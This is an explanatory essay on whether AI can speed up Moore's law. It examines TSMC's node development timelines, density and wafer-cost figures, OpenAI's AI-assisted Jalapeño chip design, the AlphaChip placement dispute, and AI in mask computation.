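# Is Moore's law limited mainly by physical and manufacturing problems that AI cannot easily solve?

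## What Moore's law measures and how a new generation of chips is made

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors a manufacturer can fit on a chip at a given cost doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a large modern processor has tens of billions of them. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965 and settled on the two-year figure a decade later. The trend roughly held for fifty years, partly because chipmakers and their suppliers planned around it.

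The pace has since dropped. Meanwhile, AI has become useful in several parts of chipmaking, including circuit layout and defect detection. But perhaps it cannot bring the old pace back, because the remaining obstacles are mostly physical. Some layers of a chip are only a few atoms thick, factories take years to build, and experiments take months to run. Whether AI could restore the pace depends partly on what Moore's law is taken to mean and partly on how the industry gets from one generation of chips to the next.

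### Density, cost and computing power

At least three quantities go by the name of Moore's law, and they have not moved together.

Engineers usually measure Moore's law by transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area. One estimate of density uses the smallest area a transistor can occupy, which is the distance between neighbouring wires multiplied by the distance between neighbouring transistors' gates (the electrodes that switch the current). Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* uses this measure and reports that density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and grew a little more slowly until 2009. Manufacturers then turned the flat transistor on its side to form an upright fin, which kept the trend going for another decade or so. Density levels off markedly at the current 2-nanometre generation.

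Moore's own version of the law included cost per transistor. Constantin points out in *The Transistor Cliff* that Moore counted transistors at the lowest price per transistor. A denser chip whose transistors each cost more would not have qualified.

Most buyers care about computing power per dollar or per watt, which can rise without denser transistors. According to Soft Machines, Moore's law accounted for only a fraction of the gain over earlier chips made by Nvidia's H100, a processor behind much of the AI boom. Much of the rest came from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing the arithmetic that neural networks need. Packaging also helped, because the H100 combines logic and memory chips on one silicon base, with fast connections between them. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel argues optimistically from such gains that computing systems will keep improving after transistors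 stop shrinking. This is a fair reason to doubt that computers will stagnate, but such gains don't reverse the slowdown in transistor density.

For decades, denser chips were also faster and more efficient, following a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k* and lowers the voltage by the same factor. The current also falls by *k*, so the power, which is voltage times current, falls by *k*². The transistor's area falls by *k*² too, so power per square millimetre stays the same. A chip with twice as many transistors in the same space therefore runs no hotter, and each transistor switches faster.

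Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage without current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off, so from then on adding transistors produced more heat. Constantin notes that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Smaller transistors still save some power, but less than they would under Dennard scaling.

### From laboratory to volume production

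The industry calls one generation of manufacturing technology a node. The number in a node's name once corresponded to a real length on the chip but no longer does, and Soft Machines describes it as purely a marketing device. The nodes that matter most now belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs. They are N3, then N2 (the newest in volume production), then A16, A14 and their variants.

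A node starts with research on materials and devices, in which physicists and engineers decide on the transistor's design. For N2, TSMC replaced the fin with a stack of thin silicon sheets, each surrounded by the gate. This research has no standard length because it ends only when someone finds a structure that a factory can make by the billion.

Process development comes next. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Each operation has a recipe, such as the gas flows, pressure and power for an etch. Engineers have to find recipes, and an order of steps, that reliably produce working transistors. They do this in learning cycles, in which they change something, run wafers, measure them and decide what to change next. The work starts years before any product goes on sale. In April 2025, about three years before it planned to sell A14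 chips, TSMC (2025) reported that A14's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was ahead of schedule, so it must already have been running test wafers for some time.

This work produces the design rules, which set how narrow a wire may be, how close two features may lie and much else. The rules determine how much work customers must do to adopt a new node. A13, a slightly smaller version of A14, keeps A14's rules, so customers can move a design from A14 to A13 with little change. A14 itself requires new design tools, ready-made circuit blocks and methods, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

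Chip design overlaps with process development because customers can start work using preliminary design rules. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, software turns the description into logic gates and wires, and the design then goes through long rounds of checking. According to TSMC (2026), an early-access programme let customers start designing car chips for the N3 family in 2023, and the automotive version, N3A, entered production in 2026. Those three years are probably longer than usual, because car chips need extra qualification.

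At tape-out, the designers hand over the finished design for manufacture. Specialists then make the chip's masks, dozens of patterned plates whose images a lithography machine projects onto the wafer.

The fab then builds the circuits on wafers, layer by layer. For a typical layer, one machine lays down a film and another coats it with resist, a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine prints the pattern in the resist, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres for the finest layers. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etch cuts the pattern into the exposed film below. Cleaning, polishing and measurement come in between. The full set of layers takes a thousand steps or more, and a wafer spends months in the fab. An engineer who changes an early step may wait nearly that long to see the full effect on a finished circuit, although measurements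 along the way and shortened test runs give earlier hints.

Electrical tests at the end show which chips work. On a new node many do not, and yield keeps rising well after the first sales. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC plans "risk production" of A14, meaning early wafers made before the process is fully proven, for 2027 and volume production for 2028. N2, which is further along, entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. It brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the October earnings call. Those shares depend on price and new capacity as well as yield.

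TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach high volume (TrendForce, *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target*, 2026). SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that building a fab takes two to three of those years, with another one to two years after that. Wei also said that a customer needs about five years to understand a technology, use it and raise output together with TSMC (CNA, *迎戰三星英特爾 魏哲家：不是去7-11買牛奶、沒捷徑可走*, 2026).

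These figures deserve some caution because Wei was answering questions about Samsung, Intel and a possible Elon Musk fab, and had good reason to stress how hard it is to catch up. TSMC sometimes moves faster with a process that already works. In October 2026, according to 张, it announced another N3 fab in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half later. The company also gives dates for whole nodes, not for each step, so it is unclear how those five to seven years are divided.

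A node takes five to seven years to develop, but TSMC introduces a new one about every three years, so it must have at least two in progress at once. Cutting a year from the development of a single node would bring that node forward by a year, but the pace of improvement rises only if the intervals between nodes shrink or each node brings a larger gain.

### The present pace

TSMC says that A14 will have more than 20% higher logic density than N2, where logic means the circuits that compute, as opposed to those that store data. To turn a gain into a yearly rate, take the density ratio *r* and the number of years *t* between the two nodes:

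annual growth = *r*^(1/*t*) − 1

With *r* = 1.2 and *t* = 3, this comes to 6.3% a year. The old pace of doubling every two years was 41% a year, which would have multiplied density by 2.8 over three years.

The 6% is a lower bound, because TSMC wrote "more than" 20%. Tom's Hardware gives the logic gain as 1.23 times, or about 7% a year. Timing makes slightly more difference. If A14 arrived at the very start of 2028, the interval would be nearer two and a quarter years and the rate about 8%. For a whole chip, 20% looks more like an upper bound. TSMC's standard mix is half logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits, and SemiWiki reports that Wei described the density gain across the chip as "close to 20%".

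The neighbouring steps are no faster. N2 has about 15% higher transistor density than N3, which came three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. A13, due in 2029, takes up 6% less area than A14, which makes it about 1.06 times as dense.

| Step | Density ratio | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, doubling every two years | 2.00 | 2 | 41% |
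| 1994–2002, from Soft Machines | 2.00 | 2.2 | 37% |
| N3 to N2 | 1.15 | 3 | 4.8% |
| N2 to A14, lower bound | 1.20 | 3 | 6.3% |
| N2 to A13, lower bound | 1.28 | 4 | 6.3% |

At 6.3% a year, density doubles in a little over eleven years, close to the industry forecast Kressel cites of one doubling in ten years.

Other entries on the roadmap are smaller steps. N2U, planned for 2028, adds 2 to 3% to the logic density of N2P, a variant of N2. A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the chip and is 7 to 10% denser than N2P. TSMC has moved its listed date for A16 from 2026 to 2027, but it is doubtful that engineering caused the delay. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Tom's Hardware that the process would be ready in 2026 and that volume depended on customers. *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* (李, 2026) relays a later press report that TSMC had finished development and was aiming for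 volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026 after all. None of the nodes through 2029 use High-NA, the newest and most expensive kind of EUV machine.

Energy efficiency is improving faster than density. A14 should need 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, so the same electricity would do 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work. Over three years, that is a gain of 10 to 13% a year, about twice the growth rate of density but still far below the pace during the era of Dennard scaling.

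By the same formula, if AI halved the interval between nodes to eighteen months and each node still multiplied density by 1.2, density would grow by about 13% a year. That would be double today's pace but less than a third of the old 41%. To return to 41% with gains of this size, TSMC would need a new node roughly every six months.

### What a transistor costs

Foundries, or contract chipmakers, sell wafers, and the price per transistor is the wafer price divided by the number of transistors on it. TechNode (2025) put the price of an N2 wafer at about $30,000, which is 10 to 20% above an average of $25,000 to $27,000 for the 3-nanometre process. Because transistor density also rose by 15%, the price per transistor barely changed, ending up between 3% lower and 4% higher.

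Other estimates are less favourable. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* puts the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at only $18,000 to $20,000, and on those figures the price per transistor rose by 30 to 45%. TSMC does not publish its prices, and large customers negotiate their own, so the range of estimates is unlikely to narrow soon. Even at the favourable end, the price per transistor has more or less stopped falling.

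Sources also disagree about when the decline ended. Constantin, using data from the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS), dates the end to 2011 and the 28-nanometre node. In Live in the Future's series, the price falls at every node from 2004 until 3 nanometres, where it reaches $0.97 per billion transistors, and then rises by 22% to $1.18 at 2 nanometres. Multiplying the highest quoted density by the entire area of a 300-millimetre wafer, then dividing the wafer price by the result, reproduces this second series. The method assumes that every square millimetre holds working transistors packed as tightly as the process allows. No real wafer comes near that, and the gap is probably widest on new nodes with low yields. The series also assumes a price of $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. With TechNode's prices instead, the 22% rise becomes a small fall. These numbers support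 little more than the conclusion that the decline ended sometime between 2011 and now.

Chip prices also differ from the cost of making the chips. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so on average about a third of what customers paid went on making the wafers. Demand for AI chips has given the company room to charge more. *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (董, 2026) reports that TSMC has raised some N3 prices by up to 15% and plans a further 5 to 10% on N2, N3 and N5 by early 2027. Customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they first ordered will reportedly pay another 10 to 15% on top, according to *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026). That surcharge reflects a shortage of fabs and has little to do with the physics of small transistors.

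Manufacturing has also become more expensive. According to IBS estimates reported by TechSpot, a 2-nanometre fab producing 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, some $8 billion more than a 3-nanometre fab. Spread over five years at full output, the $28 billion comes to more than $9,000 a wafer, excluding materials, power and staff. By comparison, a 28-nanometre wafer sold for roughly $3,000 in 2014.

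A14's density gain is about 1.2 times, so a wafer could cost no more than about $36,000 if the price per transistor is to hold steady. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports a rumoured price for A16 that is 50% higher than N2's, for a node that is at most 10% denser. If the rumour is right, buyers of A16 will pay over a third more per transistor. They may well do so, since data centres care a great deal about power use, but Moore's measure did not include power.

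### Where AI could act

The bottleneck in this chain is the step whose improvement would most raise the pace. It need not be the longest step or the one engineers find hardest. If customers can finish their designs while TSMC is still working on the process, halving design time does not bring the node any sooner, even if it saves money. A step could also be the bottleneck because it limits how much density each node gains.

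The most familiar use of AI in chip development is to speed up computation. Chipmakers simulate circuits, light and chemical reactions, and some of these simulations are very slow. A surrogate model, which is trained to stand in for a simulation or a real experiment, can give nearly the same answer in a fraction of the time. How much this helps depends on whether the simulation was delaying other work.

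Process engineers can also use AI to choose better experiments. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible recipes, and each trial uses up wafers and machine time. In Bayesian optimization, they use a statistical model of the results so far to choose each new experiment. Each learning cycle still takes as long, but they may need fewer cycles.

The last part is the physical work of growing films, etching, moving and measuring wafers, and putting up buildings. AI can control a machine or schedule the movement of wafers between machines, and it may find a faster recipe for a step, but the wafer still has to go through that step.

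AI may not easily overcome the physical and manufacturing limits on Moore's law, because a new node needs fabs that take years to build and wafers that take months to process, and only real wafers show whether billions of transistors work together. However, much of the time goes on calculating, choosing what to try and working out what went wrong. AI that did these things better could reach a working process in fewer rounds, or find a denser one that engineers would have missed.

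## Chip design: OpenAI's Jalapeño

Chip designers work almost entirely on computers, so AI can help them without waiting for a factory. The best-known recent example is Jalapeño, a processor that OpenAI developed with Broadcom, which helps other firms turn chip designs into products. Jalapeño is designed to run finished AI models for users (inference), not to train new ones. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process.

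OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026 and said that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. The company believes no advanced custom chip has ever been developed faster. *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that such chips usually take 18 to 24 months. OpenAI planned to deploy the first systems by the end of 2026.

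### What the nine months cover

The nine months run from the first hardware code to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of a talk by OpenAI's engineers. Hardware code is text that describes what a circuit does on each tick of the chip's clock. OpenAI had a concept for the architecture in late 2024, before this stage began. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025 in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

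Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* uses the usual 18 to 24 months for the whole path from concept to tape-out, not just the coding stage, and describes that pace as fast. Jalapeño took about a year from its late-2024 concept, so a fairer estimate of the saving is six to twelve months. If the count starts at the first hiring, the saving is only two to eight months.

After tape-out, the chip still had to go through the fab, testing and a revision. Shan and colleagues reported in August that a second version, with about 25% better performance per watt, was already in production at the fab, and that most of the output would come near the end of 2027. The end of 2027 is about 33 months after the first hardware code was written. If the coding stage had taken 18 months instead of nine, the whole project would have taken about 42 months, so halving that stage saves roughly a fifth of the total time.

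### How much of the gain came from AI

OpenAI attributes the speed to close collaboration between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's experience, and its own models. It has since described in some detail how the models helped.

Engineers began using GPT-4o, now an old model, on the design in early 2025. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), which summarises a technical report OpenAI published in November, the models redesigned arithmetic circuits throughout the chip. One multiplier became about 15% smaller and produced its answer in one clock cycle instead of two. The logic gates took up about 13% less area in the vector unit, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once, and about 10% less in the matrix unit, which does most of the computation in a neural network. In August, OpenAI had given a figure of 8% for the vector unit, and it is unclear whether this measures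 the same thing as the 13%.

If a unit is 13% smaller, 1/0.87 = 1.15 times as many fit in the same space, which happens to equal the density gain from N3 to N2. But a new node shrinks almost all the logic on a chip, whereas these savings apply only to the gates in particular units and exclude memory. They also came from finding a smaller circuit for the same job, which designers can do only until little is left to remove.

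The models also helped shorten the schedule. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has described engineers starting hundreds of AI agents to work overnight. According to Futurum, the agents check the design, fix signals that arrive too late and reduce the chip's area, while other models read the logs and adjust the tools. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) also credits AI with shortening the rounds of design, measurement and verification.

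How much time this saved is still unknown. The most specific evidence comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said on a podcast by OpenAI (2025), a month before tape-out, that human designers could have found all of the models' optimizations. The experts often had the same ideas on their lists, but would have needed another month to reach them. The blog post *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) concludes from this that AI saved a few weeks and that Broadcom's experience accounted for most of the remaining time saved. That is a reasonable reading of Brockman, but he was talking about reductions in area, so the estimate probably leaves out some of the time that Ho's agents saved in verification, often the longest stage of a design.

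Broadcom's contribution was large. It had already built custom chips for Google and Meta, and it had a library of tested circuits, networking chips and an established process for manufacturing at TSMC. Brockman said on the same podcast that OpenAI could not have started from scratch without Broadcom. Nobody designed the same chip without AI, or with a less experienced partner, so it is impossible to tell how much AI and Broadcom each contributed to the nine-month timeline.

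A later project with the chipmaker AMD is better evidence that AI can help without Broadcom. OpenAI's models rewrote the hardware code for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, which engineers had already optimized heavily, and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI said the work took less than five months and would normally take about a year. AMD put some of the changes into chips it recently sent for manufacture, 凤凰网 reports. Gains on AMD's next flagship CPU were in the single digits.

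### Why design suits AI

When an AI model suggests a smaller multiplier, engineers can quickly test whether it works. One program checks that the new circuit gives the same answers as the old one, and another turns the code into gates and estimates their area and speed. Each trial needs only a computer, so engineers can run hundreds overnight and lose only some computing time when an idea fails.

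This works because designers trust their simulators. Software can often prove that two digital logic circuits behave identically. Performance predictions are less exact but still good. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's whole-chip simulator came within 5% of the hardware's measured performance.

Brockman's account of the final weeks shows how far the team trusted these checks. As the deadline approached, the engineers chose not to stop and study the models' changes. They let the models continue until time ran out and looked at the changes afterwards.

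Engineers have to catch errors before tape-out, when the design is sent to be manufactured. Mistakes are far more expensive to fix after that, because correcting a fault in finished silicon can cost millions of dollars and take months of work.

### From hardware code to wires

AI is not equally good at all the tasks between an idea and a tape-out.

The first task is writing the hardware code. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* cites Nvidia's Mark Ren, who compared AI results on several tests in 2025. Models passed more than 70% of the problems in VerilogEval, which asks for single modules of under 100 lines, but only 10 to 40% of those in CVDP, which are closer to industrial work. Those results are now old, and the AMD project shows that newer models can improve production code. In November, OpenAI also reported using GPT-6 Astra to improve processor cores based on RISC-V, a free instruction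 set.

Improved code is easier to check than code written from scratch, because the old version defines exactly what the new one must do, while a written specification can be vague or incomplete. AMD's gains therefore don't show how well a model would do with a large new chip.

Verification takes up more than half the schedule on many projects. Engineers run huge numbers of tests and track their coverage, the share of possible situations the tests have exercised. The Japanese chipmaker Renesas used VSO.ai, a tool from the design-software company Synopsys that learns which tests reach new situations. The tool cut the number of coverage holes, or untested situations, tenfold and raised productivity by 30%. The figures come from the vendor and its customer, and testing a new situation doesn't necessarily reveal a bug, but the result suggests that AI can remove a good deal of repetition from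 the longest stage.

The next step is placement, in which software decides where the circuits go on the chip. Many companies now use AI to tune the settings of conventional placement software. Samsung used another Synopsys tool, DSO.ai, on a 2-nanometre design and reported 12% higher performance, 25% lower power and 5% less area.

Routing then connects the circuits with wires on a stack of metal layers. The wires must obey the design rules, and fixing one violation can easily cause another. In *NVCell* (2021), Haoxing Ren and Matthew Fojtik of Nvidia applied reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to wiring inside standard cells. Standard cells are the small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, that designers use to build a chip. For over 90% of the simpler cells in an industrial library, the program's layouts were as small as or smaller than the existing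 ones.

### The dispute over Google's placement method

Researchers have long disputed whether AI is better than older software at placement. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement-learning system, now called AlphaChip, in *Nature*. It placed macros, which are large prebuilt blocks such as memories, in under six hours. They reported that its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers.

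Google's main evidence is that it uses AlphaChip to design its own AI processors, the TPUs. In 2024 it reported that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of one TPU generation, with wires 6.2% shorter than in layouts by human experts. Shorter wires generally reduce power use and signal delay. Google would be unlikely to use AlphaChip for several generations of an important product if it made the chips worse.

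Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and compared it with simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones as it goes on. The older technique generally did as well or better. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, argues that the test was unfair because Kahng's group had not first trained the system on other chips, had given it much less computing power and had stopped training too early.

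Kahng's group addressed much of this objection in 2025. As *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* describes, the researchers gave Google's released pretrained model enough computing power to finish training. Simulated annealing still matched or beat it on public designs in less time. Google could reply that it advises users to pretrain the model on their own designs, and that public test chips differ from TPUs. But outsiders cannot check the TPU results because Google keeps those designs private.

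The two sides are partly answering different questions. Google compared AlphaChip with human engineers, and Kahng's group compared it with another program. AlphaChip could well produce better TPUs than engineers working by hand, even if simulated annealing would have done the same with fewer resources. On the public evidence, automated search is useful for placement, but reinforcement learning has no clear advantage over other kinds of search.

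Placement programs usually optimize rough proxies for chip quality, such as estimated wire length. Another study, ChiPBench, found that better scores on these proxies do not reliably make the finished design faster or more efficient. This problem affects both methods.

### More computing without denser transistors

As the H100 showed, AI chips can become much faster without a matching rise in transistor density.

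At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how the company's processors had become about a thousand times faster at inference in ten years. The separate gains multiply together:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 4.0 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process, 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 | 1.3 |
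| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.0 |

A factor of 2.5 over ten years is 9.6% a year, while the total doubled every year. But Dally's breakdown probably understates how much smaller transistors helped. The number of transistors on Nvidia's largest chip rose from about 7 billion to 80 billion over this period. Without the smaller transistors, the chips would have had much less room for the extra arithmetic circuits that the new instructions control.

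The largest factor came from number formats. A computer stores a number in a fixed number of bits, and multiplying two numbers works much like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one is multiplied by every digit of the other. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers therefore needs about 8 × 8 = 64 small cells, while one for two 4-bit numbers needs only 16. Halving the number of bits makes the multiplier about four times smaller. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes it 16 times smaller, which is Dally's factor.

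Neural networks tolerate such coarse numbers surprisingly well. Jalapeño does up to 3.4 quadrillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 13.4 quadrillion with 4-bit ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. That increase is close to the expected factor of four. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so chips of this kind store an extra scaling factor for each small group of numbers. Precision cannot be cut much further, since two bits allow only four values and one bit allows two.

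The more complex instructions reduced overhead. Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction. For a simple multiply-and-add, this takes about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic, according to Dally's figures. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers spreads that energy over many operations, so the overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic.

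Jalapeño has a specialised circuit for the same purpose, called a systolic array. It is a grid of multipliers in which the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay in place while the input data flow past. The chip reads each weight from memory once and then uses it in many multiplications.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) is a design study for an extremely specialised chip, with one model's weights built into its metal wiring. Its estimated energy efficiency is about 1,000 times that of a graphics processor, on a 5-nanometre process that is several years old. However, each new model needs new chips. If the weights change every year, the estimated cost advantage over a cluster of Nvidia H100s falls to about 8.6 times. That would still be a large gain, but nobody has shown it in a working chip.

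Advanced packaging connects several pieces of silicon so closely that they work almost as one chip. A lithography machine can print only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, and Jalapeño's main computing die already fills that area, so designers who want more silicon have to put more dies in the package. Jalapeño also has stacks of fast memory beside the processor, which shortens the distance data travel. According to Futurum, Broadcom's newest packaging method stacks dies face to face and can combine more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon. Connections between the stacked dies use a tenth of the power they needed with the earlier method. But the buyer still pays for all that silicon, so packaging does little to reduce the cost per transistor.

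Nvidia's later chips broadly fit Dally's breakdown. The H100 does about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. Its successor, the B300, has two dies of similar size, made on a refined version of the same 5-nanometre process, and each does about 7.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Podcast Digest's *Chip design from the bottom up* gives the B300's 4-bit speed as three times its 8-bit speed, so each die would do about 2.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. Of the 3.75-fold gain per die, a factor of 3 came from narrower numbers and only 1.25 from everything else. If number formats stop shrinking, overall gains will slow unless architecture improves much faster.

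### Jalapeño's benchmarks

In August 2026, OpenAI published results from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. The tests ran three openly available models on Jalapeño and on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300. At peak output, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia chips and completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. OpenAI calculated the per-watt figures from each chip's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for the Nvidia chips.

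OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño produced 54 to 104 times as much output per kilowatt as the Nvidia system. This comparison applies only at the fastest response speed the Nvidia system could reach, where that system produces very little. The figures matter to users who need extremely quick answers, but they are a poor guide to general efficiency.

Shan and colleagues object to comparing Jalapeño with Blackwell rather than with Nvidia's newer Rubin. Rubin uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, taped out a month earlier and was already reaching customers in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples. They estimate that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell-based GB200, a far larger gain over Blackwell than OpenAI reports for Jalapeño.

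Even so, Jalapeño comes out ahead of Rubin per megawatt in their comparison, and about level per dollar. Rubin's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words and the large model checks them together. Jalapeño's did not, so it may have room to improve. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, although the SemiAnalysis team watched the benchmark runs in its laboratory. The tests also used single requests of a fixed size, not the long AI agent sessions that put more strain on a system.

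The comparison with Rubin is also more useful for judging design, because TSMC makes both chips on N3P and their computing dies are similar in size. Jalapeño's peak speed is 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per watt. A Rubin die does 17.5 quadrillion at 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt. Jalapeño's advantage in practice therefore seems to come mostly from keeping its arithmetic circuits busy. OpenAI paired each group of cores with its own section of memory, so data travel less and the circuits sit idle less.

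### Where design affects density

Jalapeño taped out on a 3-nanometre process in the same quarter that TSMC's N2 entered volume production. If OpenAI could move its next design to a newer node within months, it would have denser chips earlier, but TSMC's schedule would stay the same.

Design does affect density through design-technology co-optimization, in which process engineers and circuit designers develop the transistors, the design rules and the standard cells together. The area of a standard cell is roughly:

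cell area = (wire tracks across the cell × wire spacing) × (gates along the cell × gate spacing)

A conventional shrink reduces the two spacings, while co-optimization reduces the number of tracks or gates that a cell needs. If engineers can rearrange a cell to be 6 tracks high instead of 7.5, without moving the wires closer together, its area falls by 20% and 1.25 times as many cells fit in the same space. That is slightly more than TSMC expects to gain from N2 to A14.

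A shorter cell saves space but leaves less room for the transistors, which then carry less current and may switch more slowly. It also leaves fewer paths for wires, so the router may have to spread the cells apart and lose some of the space saved. A16 can ease this wiring problem because its power wiring is on the back of the chip, which frees tracks on the front.

AI could help engineers explore more of these trade-offs. Engineers judge a proposed set of design rules by creating a library of cells that obey the rules, then building a trial chip layout from those cells. Dally said in 2022 that moving a cell library to a new process took about ten people most of a year. NVCell, running on a couple of graphics processors, could lay out 92% of the cells in a few days, leaving the rest to human designers. At that speed, a process team could compare many sets of rules before committing to one.

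Engineers can use the layouts to find which rules would give the densest chip, but not whether a fab can manufacture it. Placing a cell's parts closer together leaves less margin for a misplaced edge or a badly filled contact, and engineers need test wafers to find out how often those faults occur.

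## Computing the mask: lithography software at TSMC and in the laboratory

If mask makers copied a finished layout exactly onto a mask, corners would print rounded, lines would come out short and some neighbouring shapes would merge. Chipmakers therefore use software to distort the pattern in advance, so that the mask prints something close to what the designers drew. This takes more computer time than any other computation in chip manufacturing. NVIDIA (2024) estimates that one chip's masks can need 30 million processor hours or more.

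Circuit designers can largely trust their simulators, but mask software has to predict how light will change a film of chemicals, which nobody can yet calculate from physics alone.

### Why the mask cannot be a copy

Light spreads out when it meets the fine pattern on a mask, and the optics of a lithography machine collect only part of it. The image on the wafer therefore differs from the pattern on the mask, and the difference grows as the shapes get smaller (De Bisschop, 2015, *How to make lithography patterns print*).

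Correcting the blur would be fairly easy if every shape blurred in the same way, but neighbouring shapes interact. The software calculates the brightness *I* at each point on the wafer roughly as:

*I* = λ₁|*M* ⊗ φ₁|² + λ₂|*M* ⊗ φ₂|² + …

Here *M* is the mask pattern, each φ is a blur that follows from the optics, ⊗ means applying that blur, and each λ is a weight. The interaction comes from the squaring. If light waves from two shapes reach the same spot with strengths *a* and *b*, the brightness is (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. The last term requires light from both shapes, so moving one line changes how the line next to it prints.

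The software then blurs the image again to account for chemicals spreading through the resist, and draws the printed edge where the result crosses a threshold.

Optical proximity correction (OPC) uses these predictions to adjust the mask. The usual version cuts the outline of every shape into short segments. It simulates the print, measures how far each edge is from its target, moves the segments to compensate and checks that a mask maker could still produce the result. It repeats these steps, often for a dozen rounds or more. Engineers also add assist features, which are bars too thin to print that steady the image of a nearby shape when the focus drifts.

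Engineers judge the result mainly by edge placement error, the distance between a printed edge and its target, measured at right angles to the edge. They also need to know how much the print varies, because focus and exposure dose are never exactly right. For this they simulate several combinations of focus and dose and calculate the process variation band:

band = (area that prints under at least one condition − area that prints under all of them) / length of the target edges

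The result is roughly the width of the band within which an edge can shift. A mask with a small placement error at perfect focus can still have a wide band, which means it prints well only when conditions are close to ideal.

Inverse lithography starts from the desired print and works backwards to the mask. The software divides the mask into pixels and adds up the squared differences between the simulated print and the target. It then calculates how this total would change if each pixel changed, and adjusts all the pixels in the direction that reduces it:

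new mask = old mask − step size × gradient

Because the software can put a shape anywhere, it adds assist features on its own and produces many curved outlines. These masks usually tolerate more variation in focus and dose. Researchers proposed the idea in 1981, but for decades chipmakers used it mostly to repair small trouble spots. Inverse lithography typically needs about ten times as much computing as ordinary OPC (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, 2026). Older mask-writing machines also had to build curves out of many small rectangles. Newer machines write with many electron beams at once and can draw curves directly, which leaves computing time as one of the main obstacles. *Inverse Lithography Technology (ILT) Under Chip Manufacture Context* (2026) reports that trained networks run at 10 to 100 times the speed of traditional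 inverse methods, but they need large amounts of good layout data.

### Two figures for Nvidia's cuLitho

Nvidia's cuLitho is a software library that moves mask computation from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processors (GPUs). In March 2024 Nvidia announced that cuLitho made this computation 40 to 60 times faster and that TSMC was putting the library into production. On test workloads shared with TSMC and Synopsys, the computation ran 45 times faster for curved masks and nearly 60 times faster for masks made of horizontal and vertical edges.

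In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described the gain at TSMC as a 20 to 50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over CPUs, at the same cost of ownership. TSMC therefore gets its masks somewhat sooner or does somewhat more computing for the same total spending.

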